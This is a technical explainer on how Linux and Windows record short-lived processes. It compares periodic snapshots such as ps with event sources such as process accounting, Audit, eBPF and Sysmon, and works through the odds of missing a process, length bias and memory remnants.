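# Recording short-lived processes: event streams versus periodic snapshots

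## Processes, snapshots and event streams

A process is a running program as the operating system tracks it, from creation to exit. Some processes run for months, while others, including many of the small helper programs that larger programs start, finish within milliseconds.

A record of what ran on a machine can come from snapshots or from an event stream. A snapshot records what exists at one moment, such as a list of running processes, and the time between two successive snapshots is the polling interval. An event stream is a continuous series of records to which the system adds one whenever something changes. For processes, the essential entries are the start record and the exit record, which mark when a process begins and ends. A process that starts and exits within one polling interval appears in no snapshot.

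### From fork to exit

A new process on Linux begins as a copy. An existing process, the parent, calls a function named fork, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) duplicates it. The Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the reference manual's page on that function, lists the few things that differ in the copy, which it calls the child. The child has its own process identifier (PID), a number that belongs to it while it exists. It carries the parent's number as its parent PID, and its counter of CPU time starts again from zero. Duplicating a whole program sounds expensive, but parent and child share the same memory pages until one of them writes, so the cost is little more than a copy of some tables. Programs can afford to create a process for a trivial job, and they do. (The standard C library's fork in fact goes through a more general call, clone, which also creates threads.)

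At this point two processes are running the same program. To run a different one, the child calls exec, which overwrites its memory with the new program and changes its name to that of the new file. The Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) calls it "highly misleading" to describe this as executing a new process, because the process is the old one and keeps its PID. Fork and exec are therefore separate events. A process can fork and never exec, or exec several times, so counting exec calls will give a different total from counting forks.

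A process ends when its program finishes or a signal kills it. According to the Linux man-pages' *wait(2)*, the kernel then keeps a small "zombie" entry in its process table, holding the PID, exit status and resource usage, until the parent collects this information by calling `wait`. If the parent has itself exited, a system process called init adopts the zombie and collects it. A parent can also declare in advance that it will ignore its children's exits, in which case they leave no zombies.

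When a user types "ls" to list a directory, the shell forks, the child execs the ls program, and ls prints the file names and exits. The shell, which has been waiting, then collects the exit status and shows its prompt again, all within a fraction of a second. After that, the process table has no entry for ls.

### Telling one process from another

A PID identifies a process only while that process exists. According to Corbet (2019) on the Linux news site LWN, the usual maximum is 32,768, after which the kernel returns to the start of the range and reuses free numbers. Threads use numbers from the same range. At 100 new processes a second, a machine with that limit would reach the maximum in about five and a half minutes. An administrator can raise the limit, which makes reuse rarer but still possible. Two log entries for PID 20171, an hour apart, may therefore refer to unrelated programs.

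The usual remedy for PID reuse is to pair the PID with the start time. Linux publishes both in a one-line status file for each process. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_stat(5)* (2026) lists the PID as the first field, the parent PID as the fourth, and the start time as the twenty-second, measured in clock ticks since boot. A tick is typically a hundredth of a second. For two processes to share both PID and start time, the kernel would have to go through the whole range of PIDs within one tick, which at a limit of 32,768 means creating more than three million processes a second. In practice, the pair is unique within one boot of one machine. A log that covers several boots or machines also needs to identify the boot and machine in the key, because the tick count restarts from zero at each boot.

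Software also relies on the pair of PID and start time. For example, container code in the Chromium source repository reads field 22 to check that a given PID started after the program doing the checking. LWN reader bluca (2023), in *Race-free process creation in the GNU C Library*, called start time an unreliable heuristic that had only partly worked around a real security problem, and pointed to vulnerabilities in polkit, a Linux component that decides who may perform privileged actions. The problem is a race in which a program looks up a PID, the process exits, another process takes its PID, and the program then trusts the wrong process. Linux now offers a more reliable handle, the pidfd, which according to LWN can never refer to a different process. LWN also reported that version 6.16 of the kernel can pass a pidfd to the program that examines crashes, so that PID reuse cannot cause it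 to misidentify the process.

However, a pidfd is a handle that a running program holds open, so it can't be used to look up a process that ran days ago. The objection also matters less for stored records, because matching an exit record with the right start record doesn't grant anyone privileges. PID plus start time works well for this matching, provided the start time is correct.

When a parent exits before its child, init or another designated process adopts the child, and any later listing shows the adopter's PID as the parent PID. The original parent can then be identified only from a record made while both processes existed.

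### Reading the current state

Most tools that list processes on Linux read /proc, a directory whose contents the kernel generates from its own tables when a program reads them. The Linux man page *proc_pid(5)* describes one subdirectory for each running process, named by its PID. When the kernel removes a process from the table, the subdirectory disappears, and /proc keeps no record of it.

The standard listing command, ps, reads these files once and prints what it finds. Its manual page, *ps(1)*, describes the result as "a snapshot of the current processes". The top command does much the same repeatedly. Arch Linux's *top(1)* describes a live view of the processes the kernel is managing, with a delay between updates that the user can set. In batch mode, top writes its listings to a file, so it can serve as a crude snapshot recorder.

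Both commands can omit processes that exist when the snapshot is taken. Without options, ps lists only the user's own processes on the current terminal, while an option such as -e lists every process. One setting of top hides every task that has used no CPU since the last update. Readers of old listings therefore need to know which options produced them before concluding that a missing process did not exist at the time.

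Dead processes can leave traces in a listing. A zombie whose parent has not yet collected it appears with the label "defunct". The kernel also adds the CPU time of collected children to a running total kept for their parent. ps has an option to include this total, and its manual recommends the option for systems where a parent "repeatedly forks off short-lived children to do work". The total shows that some children existed and roughly how much work they did, but not their names, how many there were or when they ran.

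A process listing is good evidence of what is running now, but after the fact the question is usually what ran earlier. Saved listings show only the processes that were alive when a listing was taken. How often a process is missed depends on how long it lives compared with the polling interval.

A complete event stream can be used to answer both questions. The processes running at time *t* are those already running when recording began, plus those with a start record before *t*, minus those with an exit record before *t*. Two snapshots can't be used to reconstruct the event stream between them, because a process that started and exited in that interval appears in neither. However, if an exit record is missing from the stream, its process stays on the reconstructed list indefinitely, whereas an error in one snapshot does not carry over into the next.

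### What "man ls" runs

The command "man ls" displays the manual page for ls. In *execsnoop For Linux* (2014), the performance engineer Brendan Gregg traced it with his own tool, which prints a line whenever a process calls exec. The trace contains nine processes, man itself and eight helpers, though the command looks like one program to the person typing it.

| PID | Parent PID | Program | What it does |
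|---|---|---|---|
| 20171 | 16743 | man | finds the page and starts the others |
| 20178 | 20171 | preconv | converts the text encoding |
| 20181 | 20171 | pager | shows the page a screenful at a time |
| 20180 | 20171 | nroff | sets up formatting for a terminal |
| 20179 | 20171 | tbl | lays out tables |
| 20184 | 20183 | locale | reports the character set in use |
| 20185 | 20180 | groff | runs the two formatting stages below |
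| 20186 | 20185 | troff | formats the text |
| 20187 | 20185 | grotty | turns the result into terminal output |

The parent column shows how the processes form a tree. Man started four helpers directly. One of them, nroff, started groff, which started troff and grotty. Running ps while the page is on the screen will normally show man and the pager, since both run until the reader quits. The other seven have usually exited by then.

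In a later run of the same command, recorded with timestamps in *execsnoop example*, nroff's first exec call and the start of grotty are less than three milliseconds apart. The tool doesn't record exits, so the trace can't show how long any of the helpers ran. The trace also has three lines for the single nroff process, although only one program actually ran. Gregg (2017), in *execsnoop.bt*, explains such repeats as failed attempts, made as the system tries each directory on its search path until it finds the program.

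In the table, PID 20181 comes before 20180 and 20179, although Linux normally assigns PIDs in ascending order. This is because a process gets its PID at fork but appears in this trace only at exec, and the three children called exec in a different order from the one in which they were forked.

Process 20183 must have existed, because it is the parent of locale, but it has no line in the trace. The likely reason, given in the manual page for Debian's *execsnoop*, is that a tool that watches exec calls does not catch a process that only forks. The trace is far richer than a listing, but it records programs loaded rather than processes created. Process 20183 was probably a copy of the shell that interprets the nroff script, created just to run locale and pass back its output. Seven more numbers between 20171 and 20187 are missing. They may belong to other forked copies, to threads or to something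 unrelated, but the trace does not show which.

### From slow machines to investigations

Gregg's post begins with a performance problem: whenever he cannot immediately explain a machine's CPU use, he wonders whether short-lived processes are causing it. The summary line in top gives the CPU use of the whole machine since the last refresh, but the rows underneath cover only processes that still exist. Work done by a process that has since exited is therefore included in the total but has no row. If a script starts thousands of such processes, the machine is busy but no listed process appears responsible. Gregg (2018), in *execsnoop.bt(8)*, describes this as a flood of processes that are not readily visible in top. Schilli, in *Watching activity in the kernel with the bpftrace tool*, concludes that querying the process list at intervals makes sense only for long-running processes.

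Short-lived processes often have mundane causes. In part of a Linux build that Gregg traced, the build tool started five processes to print five lines of a status table and ran some small shell tests twice. He advised rewriting such scripts to start fewer programs.

In an example from the same post that is closer to an investigation, eight commands ran on a cloud server within 46 milliseconds. One used curl, a program that fetches data over a network, to request data from an IP address. Nothing else appeared for nearly four minutes. Gregg asks why his system is contacting that address but does not answer. The reason seems harmless, since the neighbouring commands read the server's network settings and curl requested the server's own local addresses, as a routine configuration script would. A process listing taken every minute would very probably have missed both the request and the commands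 that help explain it.

Forensic investigators, who reconstruct what happened on a machine after a suspected break-in, later met the same blind spot and had a harder time working around it. A performance problem tends to recur, so an engineer can switch on a tracer and wait. But a break-in may happen only once, and the processes involved may have exited long before anyone suspects it, so the investigator has only what the machine was already recording.

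### Agents and processes

AI agent instances are a second kind of short-lived thing to record. An agent instance is one run of an AI model with its own task and its own context (the text the model is working from). The harness is the software that runs the instance, returns the results of its tool calls and can log what it does. The instance's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A swarm is many agent instances running at once on the same task or related tasks.

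Agent instances do not correspond one-to-one with processes. One harness process may run dozens of instances at once, while the model often runs on other machines. An instance that compiles a large program may start thousands of processes in its sandbox. Another may read a message, write a reply and finish without starting any, so even a complete record of the sandbox's processes would not show it.

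## What a periodic listing misses

Suppose a machine lists its processes every T seconds and a process lives for L seconds. If L is at least T, a listing must fall within the process's life, so the process is certain to appear. If L is shorter than T, the process appears only if it starts during the last L seconds before a listing. When every moment in the interval is an equally likely starting point, the chance of that is L/T. One formula covers both cases:

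$$P(\text{appears at least once}) = \min(1, L/T)$$

The formula assumes that start times are unrelated to the polling schedule. This is reasonable for commands that people type and for work that arrives from many independent users.

As an example, take a listing every 60 seconds and 10,000 processes with three different lifetimes.

| Lifetime | Processes | Chance of appearing | Expected to appear | Expected to be absent |
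|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 9,000 | 1 in 300 | 30 | 8,970 |
| 5 seconds | 900 | 1 in 12 | 75 | 825 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | certain | 100 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | | 205 | 9,795 |

The listings miss about 98% of the processes. The figures of 30 and 75 are averages, so listings from another day with the same workload might include 25 or 35 of the shortest processes.

Gregg's *Colony Graphs* shows the same two seconds of activity on one server drawn twice, once from one-second snapshots and once from a trace of every process. The trace contained many short-lived processes that the snapshots missed. A Baeldung tutorial uses a script that keeps starting short commands. The ps command showed none of them, but atop did, because it also reads the system's accounting records of processes that have exited.

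### Jobs that run on a schedule

Many processes start at set times rather than at random. On Linux and similar systems, a program called cron starts jobs on a schedule, normally at the beginning of a minute. Gregg traced one server on which cron ran a status script every minute. If the listings also come once a minute, the delay between the start of such a job and the next listing is almost the same every time. A job that runs for the first 0.8 seconds of each minute will never appear in listings made 30 seconds past the minute, but it will appear in nearly every listing made half a second past. The formula predicts about 19 appearances in a day of 1,440 runs, but the real number will be close to either 0 or 1,440.

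Gregg also found a monitoring check that started 500 processes in 2.4 seconds to work out how much CPU a web server was using. It ran every ten minutes, starting 72,000 processes a day. A once-a-minute listing has about a 4% chance of falling within those 2.4 seconds. If it misses the first run, it will miss later runs too, and none of these processes will ever appear. Gregg writes that the machine looked like an ordinary Apache web server in a snapshot.

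To solve this problem, the recorder should pick a new random moment within each minute to take its listing. A single random offset chosen at startup isn't enough, because every later listing would keep the same position relative to the scheduled jobs. With a new random moment each minute, the 0.8-second job has a 1 in 75 chance of being listed on every run, whenever in the minute it runs, and the expected number of appearances is again about 19 a day.

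A small drawback of randomising is that two successive listings can be almost two minutes apart, so a process that lasts 60 seconds is no longer certain to appear. One that runs from the middle of one minute to the middle of the next will appear in neither listing a quarter of the time. A process is certain to appear only if it lasts two full intervals. Randomising makes the chance of appearing known and prevents anyone from planning a short command to fall between two listings, but it doesn't increase the number of processes that appear.

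### Length bias

Periodic listings over-represent long-lived processes, an effect called length bias. In the example, the ten-minute processes are 1% of the total but 49% of those that appear at least once. Counting lines in the saved listings increases the distortion, because each ten-minute process appears in ten of them. The listings contain about 1,105 lines for these 10,000 processes, and 1,000 of those lines (90%) belong to the long-lived 1%. An analyst who uses saved listings to learn what a machine normally does will therefore learn much about its services but very little about its commands.

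Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, explains where the 90% comes from. It relates the average number of processes running to the rate at which they start and their average lifetime:

$$\text{average number running} = \text{start rate} \times \text{average lifetime}$$

The law holds for any mix of lifetimes, as long as the workload is steady over a long enough period. Suppose the 10,000 processes in the example start during each hour. About 2.8 start each second and they last 6.6 seconds on average, so about 18 are running at a typical moment. Applying the law to each group separately gives averages of 16.7 ten-minute processes, 1.25 five-second ones and 0.5 of the shortest. At least half of all listings would therefore contain none of the shortest processes, which make up 90% of the total.

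The number of lines in a listing is a poor guide to how many processes started. Eighteen running processes could be 18 services that have been up since boot, or they could be short-lived processes that start at a rate of 90 a second and last 0.2 seconds each. Linux keeps a count of forks since boot in /proc/stat, and a poller can save this number with each listing. The difference between two readings is the number of processes and threads the kernel created in between, but it doesn't identify them.

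### Estimating what was missed

Giving more weight to processes that were less likely to appear corrects for length bias, provided their chances of appearing are known. Each 0.2-second process in the listings stands for 300 that ran, and each five-second process stands for 12. Weighting the 30, 75 and 100 sightings this way recovers the original counts of 9,000, 900 and 100. Statisticians use the same method for surveys in which some people are more likely to be selected than others.

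In practice the estimate is rough. With an average of 30 sightings, chance alone will usually produce somewhere between 19 and 41, so the estimate of 9,000 could easily come out at 6,000 or 12,000. The weights also require lifetimes, and a listing gives only a process's age when the listing was made. (With random timing, that age is on average half the lifetime for processes shorter than the polling interval, which helps for large groups but not for individual processes.)

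When processes start in clusters, individual estimates vary more than the calculation above suggests, although the average is unaffected. One listing may catch several processes from a burst while the next fifty catch none. Harchol-Balter and Downey (1997), in *Exploiting Process Lifetime Distributions for Dynamic Load Balancing*, found that process starts on university Unix machines were burstier than independent random arrivals would be.

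If 8,970 processes never appeared in a listing, even a perfect estimate of the total can't supply their names, arguments or parents, or establish that a particular program ran. A program that runs once for 0.2 seconds has a 99.7% chance of being missed by once-a-minute listings, and it would have to run about 900 times, at unrelated moments, to have a 95% chance of appearing. These omissions are acceptable for someone who wants to know how much work a machine does on short commands, but an investigator is often looking for one command that ran once.

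### Polling faster

Increasing the frequency to one listing every second raises the number of processes that appear in the example from 205 to 2,800, but still misses 7,200. Catching a 0.2-second process 95% of the time requires a listing about every 0.21 seconds, or roughly 410,000 a day. Catching a ten-millisecond process with the same probability would require 95 listings a second.

Whether a machine can keep this up depends mainly on how many processes it is running. In *kernel*, a proposal to Linux developers for a faster way to read process data, Vagin (2015) timed the existing method with 30,108 processes running. The ps command took 0.836 seconds to list only PIDs and parent PIDs, about four times the 0.21-second interval. A stripped-down program that read one status file per process took 0.258 seconds, which is still too slow. Most of the time goes to opening, reading and closing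 a separate file for every process. Vagin's proposed interface returned data on many processes per request, in binary form, and took 0.052 seconds. CRIU's *Task diag*, a page from a project that saves and restores running programs, gives similar timings for 50,000 processes, 0.279 seconds with the existing files and 0.051 seconds with the new interface.

Tools that collect more about each process take longer. Vagin's proposal includes timings by another developer, David Ahern, for perf, a Linux profiling tool that has to go through every thread when it starts:

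| Processes and threads | Reading /proc | Proposed interface |
|---|---|---|
| 7,440 | 0.77 s | 0.096 s |
| 50,000 | 11.3 s | 2.2 s |
| over 80,000 | 32.1 s | 3.9 s |

The time per thread roughly quadrupled between the smallest and the largest test, so big machines do worse than simple scaling suggests.

These timings are more than ten years old, and most machines have far fewer than 30,000 processes. If the running time of ps falls in proportion, a listing of 300 processes takes around 8 milliseconds, and running one every 0.21 seconds would use about 4% of one processor. Fast polling is therefore practical on a small machine, but it is wasteful. The listings would add up to about 120 million lines a day, almost all of them repeated entries for services that are still running. If the recorder starts ps afresh each time, it also adds 410,000 short-lived processes a day to the machine it is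 monitoring. A resident program that reads /proc and saves only the changes would avoid both problems, but its output would then resemble an event stream that still lacks some events.

A scan also takes time. *Re* (Luethi, 2004), a message in a mailing-list discussion about access to /proc, quotes another developer's description of how the kernel then built its list of processes. The kernel picked out 20 processes at a time and released its lock on the process table between batches, so processes could start and exit before the list was finished. Programs that read /proc add another delay. In Vagin's test, the stripped-down reader fetched about a thousand PIDs at a time before opening the corresponding files. At the speed he measured, up to about 9 milliseconds could pass between fetching a PID and opening its file. If a process exits in that gap, the reader has its PID but can't read its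 file.

A scan reads processes one after another, so a listing can contain two processes that never existed at the same time. The first exits just after the scan has passed it, and the second starts after that but before the scan reaches its PID. This hardly matters for processes that last seconds, but a process that lasts only a few milliseconds is less likely to appear than L/T, its lifetime divided by the interval between scans, would suggest. Shortening the interval does not fix this error.

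### How long processes live

The polling interval should depend on how long processes last. Harchol-Balter and Downey measured over a million processes on academic Unix machines used for teaching, research and administration. The average lifetime was 0.4 seconds. Typically, fewer than 4% of processes lasted more than two seconds, but these accounted for more than 60% of the processor load. Among processes that lasted more than one second, the chance of exceeding *t* seconds was about 1/*t*, so roughly one in ten reached ten seconds and one in a hundred reached a hundred.

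These figures are all in CPU time, however, because they come from lastcomm, a command that reports how long each finished process spent on the processor. Whether a listing catches a process depends on its elapsed time, which includes time spent waiting. A text editor can stay open all afternoon and use less than a second of CPU time. If the processes in this sample had existed only while they were using the processor, once-a-minute listings would have shown at most 0.7% of them. The true share must have been higher, but it can't be calculated from these data. The workload is also nearly thirty years old.

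Gregg's traces from 2014 measure the time from each process's creation to its exit, but only for a handful of servers that he picked because they were interesting. One awk command, a small text-processing job, lasted 42 milliseconds. On another machine, the longest of the short-lived processes was a monitoring job that took 815 milliseconds, and two of its children took 311 milliseconds each. Some processes started by a Ruby on Rails web application ran for three to four seconds. A listing taken every minute would have a 0.07% chance of catching the awk command and about a 6% chance of catching each of these Rails processes. The busiest example was a search server that forked a new process for every request and created about 17,000 in five minutes.

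Published samples of elapsed process lifetimes are so limited that an administrator would do better to trace a machine for a day and measure how long its processes last than to use a published figure.

Containers are programs packaged to run in their own isolated environments. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of them lived for one minute or less and 74% for five minutes or less. A container that lives for at most a minute has at most a one in five chance of appearing in a listing taken every five minutes, so the listings would miss at least 48% of all containers. Sysdig attributes only a fraction of the one-minute lifetimes to errors. Many of these containers are built to do one brief job, such as running a test or handling a single request.

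Sysdig sells container security and draws the data from its own customers, so the sample isn't neutral. Red Hat's *4 container usage takeaways from the 2019 sysdig report* (2019) raised this point about an earlier edition. That edition used five days of data on more than two million containers and found that half lasted less than five minutes. Sysdig's customers may be more experienced with containers than most companies. The rise from half to 74% is probably real, but part of it could reflect a change in who the customers are.

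Serverless functions, pieces of customer code that a cloud provider runs whenever a request arrives, are even shorter-lived. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compared eight public datasets from Alibaba, Azure, Huawei, IBM and Globus, a platform for scientific computing, and found that executions had become much shorter over the years and now often finish within a few milliseconds. The averages can be far higher because a few long executions pull them up. In Azure's 2021 data, the hourly average ranged from about 1.1 seconds to more than 17. *How Does It Function?* (Joosen, 2023) studied 1.4 trillion executions on Huawei's systems over seven months and also found very long tails, with execution times spanning several orders of magnitude.

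Some of Huawei's functions ran more than a billion times a day. If each execution of such a function took 5 milliseconds, then by Little's law only about 58 would be in progress on average, and a snapshot would record only those.

A function execution usually doesn't get its own process, though. Akbari and colleagues explain that the provider keeps the environment in memory after a request so that it can serve the next one without a startup delay. A process listing on the provider's machine may show the same process for an hour while that process handles thousands of requests. Even a perfect record of process starts and exits would omit those requests; only a request log would contain them.

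### When listings are enough

Listings work well for processes that reliably outlive the polling interval. Web servers, databases and other services run for days, so a listing every minute is enough to show which were up. When Gregg traced one application server for five minutes, the number of web server and Ruby processes didn't change, and every new process he saw was short-lived.

A service that appears in two successive listings may still have crashed and restarted between them. A restart is easy to spot if the listings include start times. Otherwise, the usual clue is a new PID.

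Listings are also adequate for measuring load at a given moment, such as how much memory the running processes occupy. Length bias does no harm here, because a process that has exited no longer occupies memory. The same files are less suited to showing that a program did not run. A service's absence from them is good evidence that it did not run, but the absence of a command that takes a fraction of a second is almost no evidence.

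### Remnants in memory

One kind of snapshot, a copy of the machine's entire working memory called a memory image, can contain records of processes that have already exited. When a process exits, the operating system marks the memory that held its kernel record as free but doesn't normally wipe it, so the record stays there until something else needs the space.

Finding terminated processes in a memory image takes a different method from listing the running ones. The kernel links the records of active processes into a list, and the simplest way to read an image is to follow that list. Schuster (2006), in *Searching for processes and threads in Microsoft Windows memory dumps*, pointed out that tools that work this way often miss processes that have terminated or that malware has unlinked from the list. The alternative is to scan the whole image for anything that looks like a process record.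 Fortuna (2026), in *From RAM to revelation*, describes how this works on Windows, where the kernel labels each small block of its memory with a four-character tag. The tag for process records was traditionally "Proc", and the psscan command in Volatility, a widely used memory-analysis program, could search for it. Windows 10 disguises some of the structures this search relies on, so tools now need a slower search.

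Schuster (2008), in *The impact of Microsoft Windows pool allocation strategies on memory forensics*, tested how long the remnants of ended processes last in memory. He started 100 processes on a Windows XP virtual machine, waited for the system to settle, and then ended them all, which took about four minutes. He saved the machine's memory from outside so that the copying did not disturb what he was measuring. In a second run, he used a version of the test program that caused more file activity.

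| Time after the last exit | Records found | Records found, with file activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 97 | 93 |
| 1 minute | 97 | 88 |
| 5 minutes | 93 | 88 |
| 60 minutes | 93 | 88 |
| 24 hours | 90 | 88 |

Nine out of ten after a full day is surprisingly good, but the machine was almost idle, with unneeded services switched off. Schuster calls the figure a theoretical upper bound that nobody should expect under real conditions. Windows has since changed how it manages kernel memory, so the percentages don't carry over to current versions.

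Schuster also found that Windows XP tended to reuse the most recently freed block of a given size first, so a new process could soon overwrite the record of a short-lived one. When he started three processes, ended them, and started a fourth, the fourth's record landed where the record of the most recently ended process had been. This explained the puzzle that had prompted his research. He had used a small program to hide a process and made a memory image as soon as the program finished, yet he could find no trace of the program in the image. He first suspected that it had erased its own record, but more likely the next process to start, perhaps the tool that made the image, had overwritten it.

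The order of reuse also means that the 100-process test was an easier case than it looks. All 100 processes were alive at the same time, so each needed its own block of memory. If 100 processes run one after another, each new record can overwrite the one before it, and only one or two may be left at the end. Schuster didn't test this case, and XP did not always reuse the most recently freed block, but a rapid series of short commands seems likely to leave far fewer remnants than his percentages suggest.

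The information that survives is mostly the kernel's own, such as the program's name, its PID, and its start and exit times. A process's private memory, which holds its data and, on Windows, its full command line, tends to disappear sooner. Schuster summarises an earlier experiment on Windows XP in which most such pages lasted less than five minutes. In a test on older Unix-like systems, about 90% of the freed memory observed had changed after some ten minutes. But results vary greatly with the workload, and in another test, three of four megabytes of marked kernel data were still readable after two weeks of everyday use.

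Collecting the evidence can also destroy it. In another test that Schuster cites, running a simple copying program changed about 10% of a machine's 512 megabytes of memory, and running a full set of investigation tools changed about 30%. An investigator looking for exited processes should therefore make the memory image before starting anything else. A remnant is strong evidence that a process ran, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it didn't, because the record may have been overwritten.

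### Windows Prefetch

Windows desktops also keep a record of past programs on disk, as a side effect of Prefetch, a feature that makes programs start faster. For each program, Windows saves a small file with the program's name, the number of times it has run, the times of up to eight recent runs, and the files it loaded while starting. These files survive a reboot, which the remnants in memory normally do not.

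A Prefetch file can show that a short-lived program ran even when every listing missed it. But the file summarizes a program's runs instead of recording each process. If a command ran 9,000 times, the file would contain a run count and eight start times, but no exit times, PIDs or parent processes. Prefetch is also normally turned off on Windows Server.

*Forensic analysis of the Windows telemetry for diagnostics* (2020) compares Prefetch with other traces of program use, including the usage data that Windows collects for Microsoft. One entry in that data covers about two minutes of Chrome activity and counts one new process. Investigators can tell from such entries which programs were running around a given time, but exact start and exit times are hard to recover.

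## Choosing a source of start and exit records

Prefetch files and remnants in memory are by-products of other work, and neither is a complete record of what ran. Linux, Windows and macOS can all record each process start and exit, but an administrator normally has to turn this on beforehand.

On Linux, a tool can write its record at fork, exec or exit, and many tools cover only one of these.

Exec records usually include the program's arguments, but a process created by fork that never calls exec doesn't produce one. Gregg's search server forked a copy of itself for each request. If those copies never called exec, a tool that records only execs would show none of them.

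An exit record can include the process's lifetime and exit status, but it isn't written until the process ends. A log of exits therefore omits any processes that were running when the machine crashed or lost power. It also omits processes that are still running, such as a backdoor that an intruder started three weeks ago.

A log of process starts records both the backdoor and the processes that were running at the time of the crash. It can prove that a command ran, but it can't show how long the command ran or whether it succeeded.

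### Process accounting

Process accounting, a long-established Unix feature, writes exit records. According to the Linux man-pages' *acct(5)*, the kernel adds a small record to a file as each process terminates, so the records are in order of exit. Each record holds the user, start time, elapsed time, CPU time, exit status and a short command name. The kernel fills in these fields from its own data, so even a process that lasts a millisecond gets all of them.

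However, the record has no arguments or full path, so a curl command that fetched a weather forecast looks the same as one that uploaded a password file. The start time is in whole seconds and the elapsed time is in clock ticks, typically hundredths of a second, so a four-millisecond command normally has an elapsed time of zero.

A process accounting record contains the name of the last program the process executed, so if a shell replaces itself with curl, only curl appears. A process that forked and never called exec keeps its parent's name, but a flag in the record marks this case. Process accounting can therefore reveal forked copies that an exec log misses.

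PIDs and parent PIDs appear only in version 3 of the format, which depends on a kernel build option. Without them, an investigator can't reconstruct the process tree or reliably match the records with other logs. Even in version 3, the kernel looks up the parent only when the process exits, so if the original parent has already exited, the record holds the PID of the process that adopted the child.

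The monitoring program atop adds process accounting records to its periodic listings, so it can show short-lived commands that ps misses. If a process starts and exits within one interval, atop has only its accounting record, which includes the command name but not the arguments.

### The process connector

The process connector is a Linux kernel feature that sends a message to any subscribed program when a process forks, execs or exits. The kernel doesn't store these messages, so a recorder must be running to receive and save them.

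A fork message contains the IDs of the parent and the child. An exec message identifies the process that loaded a new program, and an exit message identifies the process that ended and gives its exit status. Each message has a timestamp in nanoseconds, so a recorder can measure even very short lifetimes. The recorder can also reconstruct the process tree, including forks that never led to an exec.

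The connector's messages don't include the program's path, arguments or user. The recorder has to look these up in /proc, where the entry for a short-lived process may already be gone. In that case, the connector alone may provide only evidence that a process existed, its parent process and how long it lasted.

The connector also reports threads, which Linux creates in much the same way as processes. Each message has one number for the thread and another for the process it belongs to. If the child's two numbers differ in a fork message, the child is a new thread in an existing process. A recorder that ignores this difference will greatly overcount the processes started by programs with many threads.

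### Linux Audit

Linux Audit is the kernel's security logging system, and auditd is the program that usually writes its records to disk. Audit normally doesn't log ordinary commands until an administrator adds a rule such as this one:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -k programs
```

This rule makes the kernel log every use of the two system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) that load a program. The word "exit" refers to the end of the system call, not the end of the process. The last part labels the records so they are easy to find. The rule covers 64-bit programs, and 32-bit programs need a second rule with `b32`.

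One exec usually produces several records with the same timestamp and serial number:

| Record type | Main contents |
|---|---|
| SYSCALL | success or failure, PID, parent PID, users, program |
| EXECVE | the arguments |
| CWD | the working directory |
| PATH | a file involved in the call |

The SYSCALL record includes a login user ID, which stays the same when someone logs in as an ordinary user and then switches to the administrator account, so an investigator can trace an administrator's command back to the account that person used to log in.

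The kernel collects these details during the exec call, so they survive even if the new program exits immediately. It also logs failed attempts, which can show that someone tried to run a missing or forbidden program. A count of the programs that ran should include only the records marked as successful. Adding `-F success=1` to the rule makes the kernel log only those.

Audit is a poor source of process lifetimes, although it records program starts well. The rule above records neither forks nor exits. An administrator can add rules for the system calls that create processes, but these also log new threads. A rule for `exit_group`, the call with which a process normally ends, records many exits but misses processes killed by a signal, because they don't make that call.

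### eBPF

eBPF allows an administrator to load small programs into a running Linux kernel. The kernel first checks that each program is safe to run, for example that it can't loop forever. It then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs.

For process recording, the most useful events are three tracepoints, which are fixed places in the kernel's code where tools can attach:

- `sched_process_fork`, when a process creates another
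- `sched_process_exec`, after a process has successfully loaded a program
- `sched_process_exit`, when a process or thread ends

An eBPF program at one of these tracepoints runs while the kernel is handling the event, so it can read the PID, parent, user, start time and, at exit, the exit status from kernel memory. A recorder that uses all three tracepoints can get the same events as the process connector, with these details already attached. Like the connector, it must separate threads from processes.

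A tool that uses eBPF doesn't necessarily record all of this. For example, Gregg's execsnoop.bt traces only exec calls, including failed ones such as those for nroff in the "man ls" trace. It prints at most 16 words of a command, so if the seventeenth word is the address to which the command sends data, the output won't include it.

Gregg expects the tool's overhead to be negligible at the usual rate of fewer than 100 execs a second, but he recommends testing it on machines that run large software builds. Some eBPF tools also need considerable memory. The monitoring tool osquery allocates its eBPF buffers for every processor a machine could have, including any added later. Some virtual machines report 128 possible processors. By the formula in osquery's guide, each additional 4-kilobyte buffer slot then takes 3 megabytes, so the default settings are low.

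### Windows security events

On Windows, a program normally creates a process and loads its executable in a single operation, so there is no separate fork to miss. Windows can record the start as event 4688 and the exit as event 4689 in its Security log.

Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* lists the new process's PID and full path, the PID of the process that created it, and the accounts involved. Windows 10 added the creating process's path. In the page's sample event, Explorer, the Windows desktop program, starts rundll32.exe, but the command line is empty. Rundll32 runs functions stored in other files, so without the command line the record doesn't show which function ran.

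Event 4688, which Windows logs when a process starts, leaves the command line empty by default. Turner, a Microsoft support engineer, explains in *Command line process auditing* that an administrator must enable one policy to get the event and another to include the command line. He also warns that command lines can contain passwords, which anyone with access to the Security log could then read.

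Exit records require another policy. According to Microsoft's *Audit Process Termination*, Windows writes no event when a process ends unless an administrator has configured that policy. Microsoft suggests combining the start event (4688) with the exit event (4689) to find out how long a process ran. In a sample on Detection Wiki, a reference site for security logs, event 4689 has the exit status, PID, program path and account, but no parent or command line, so those have to come from the start record.

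Windows reuses PIDs, so an analyst should match each exit with the most recent earlier start that has the same PID and check that the program paths agree. The account is a less reliable check. Microsoft notes that when one account starts a process that runs under another, the account in the exit record can differ from the creator's account in the start record.

### Sysmon

Sysmon (System Monitor) is a more detailed Windows logger that makes this matching easier. For years it was a separate download from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (February 2026) described a version built into a test release of Windows, and Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* now lists it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. An administrator still has to enable it, after uninstalling any standalone copy.

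Sysmon records process starts as event 1. Detection Wiki's *Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon › Event 1* lists its fields, which include the command line, working directory, user, hashes of the program file, and the parent's path and command line. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.) Sysmon also gives each process an identifier called a process GUID, which stays unique even when Windows reuses the PID.

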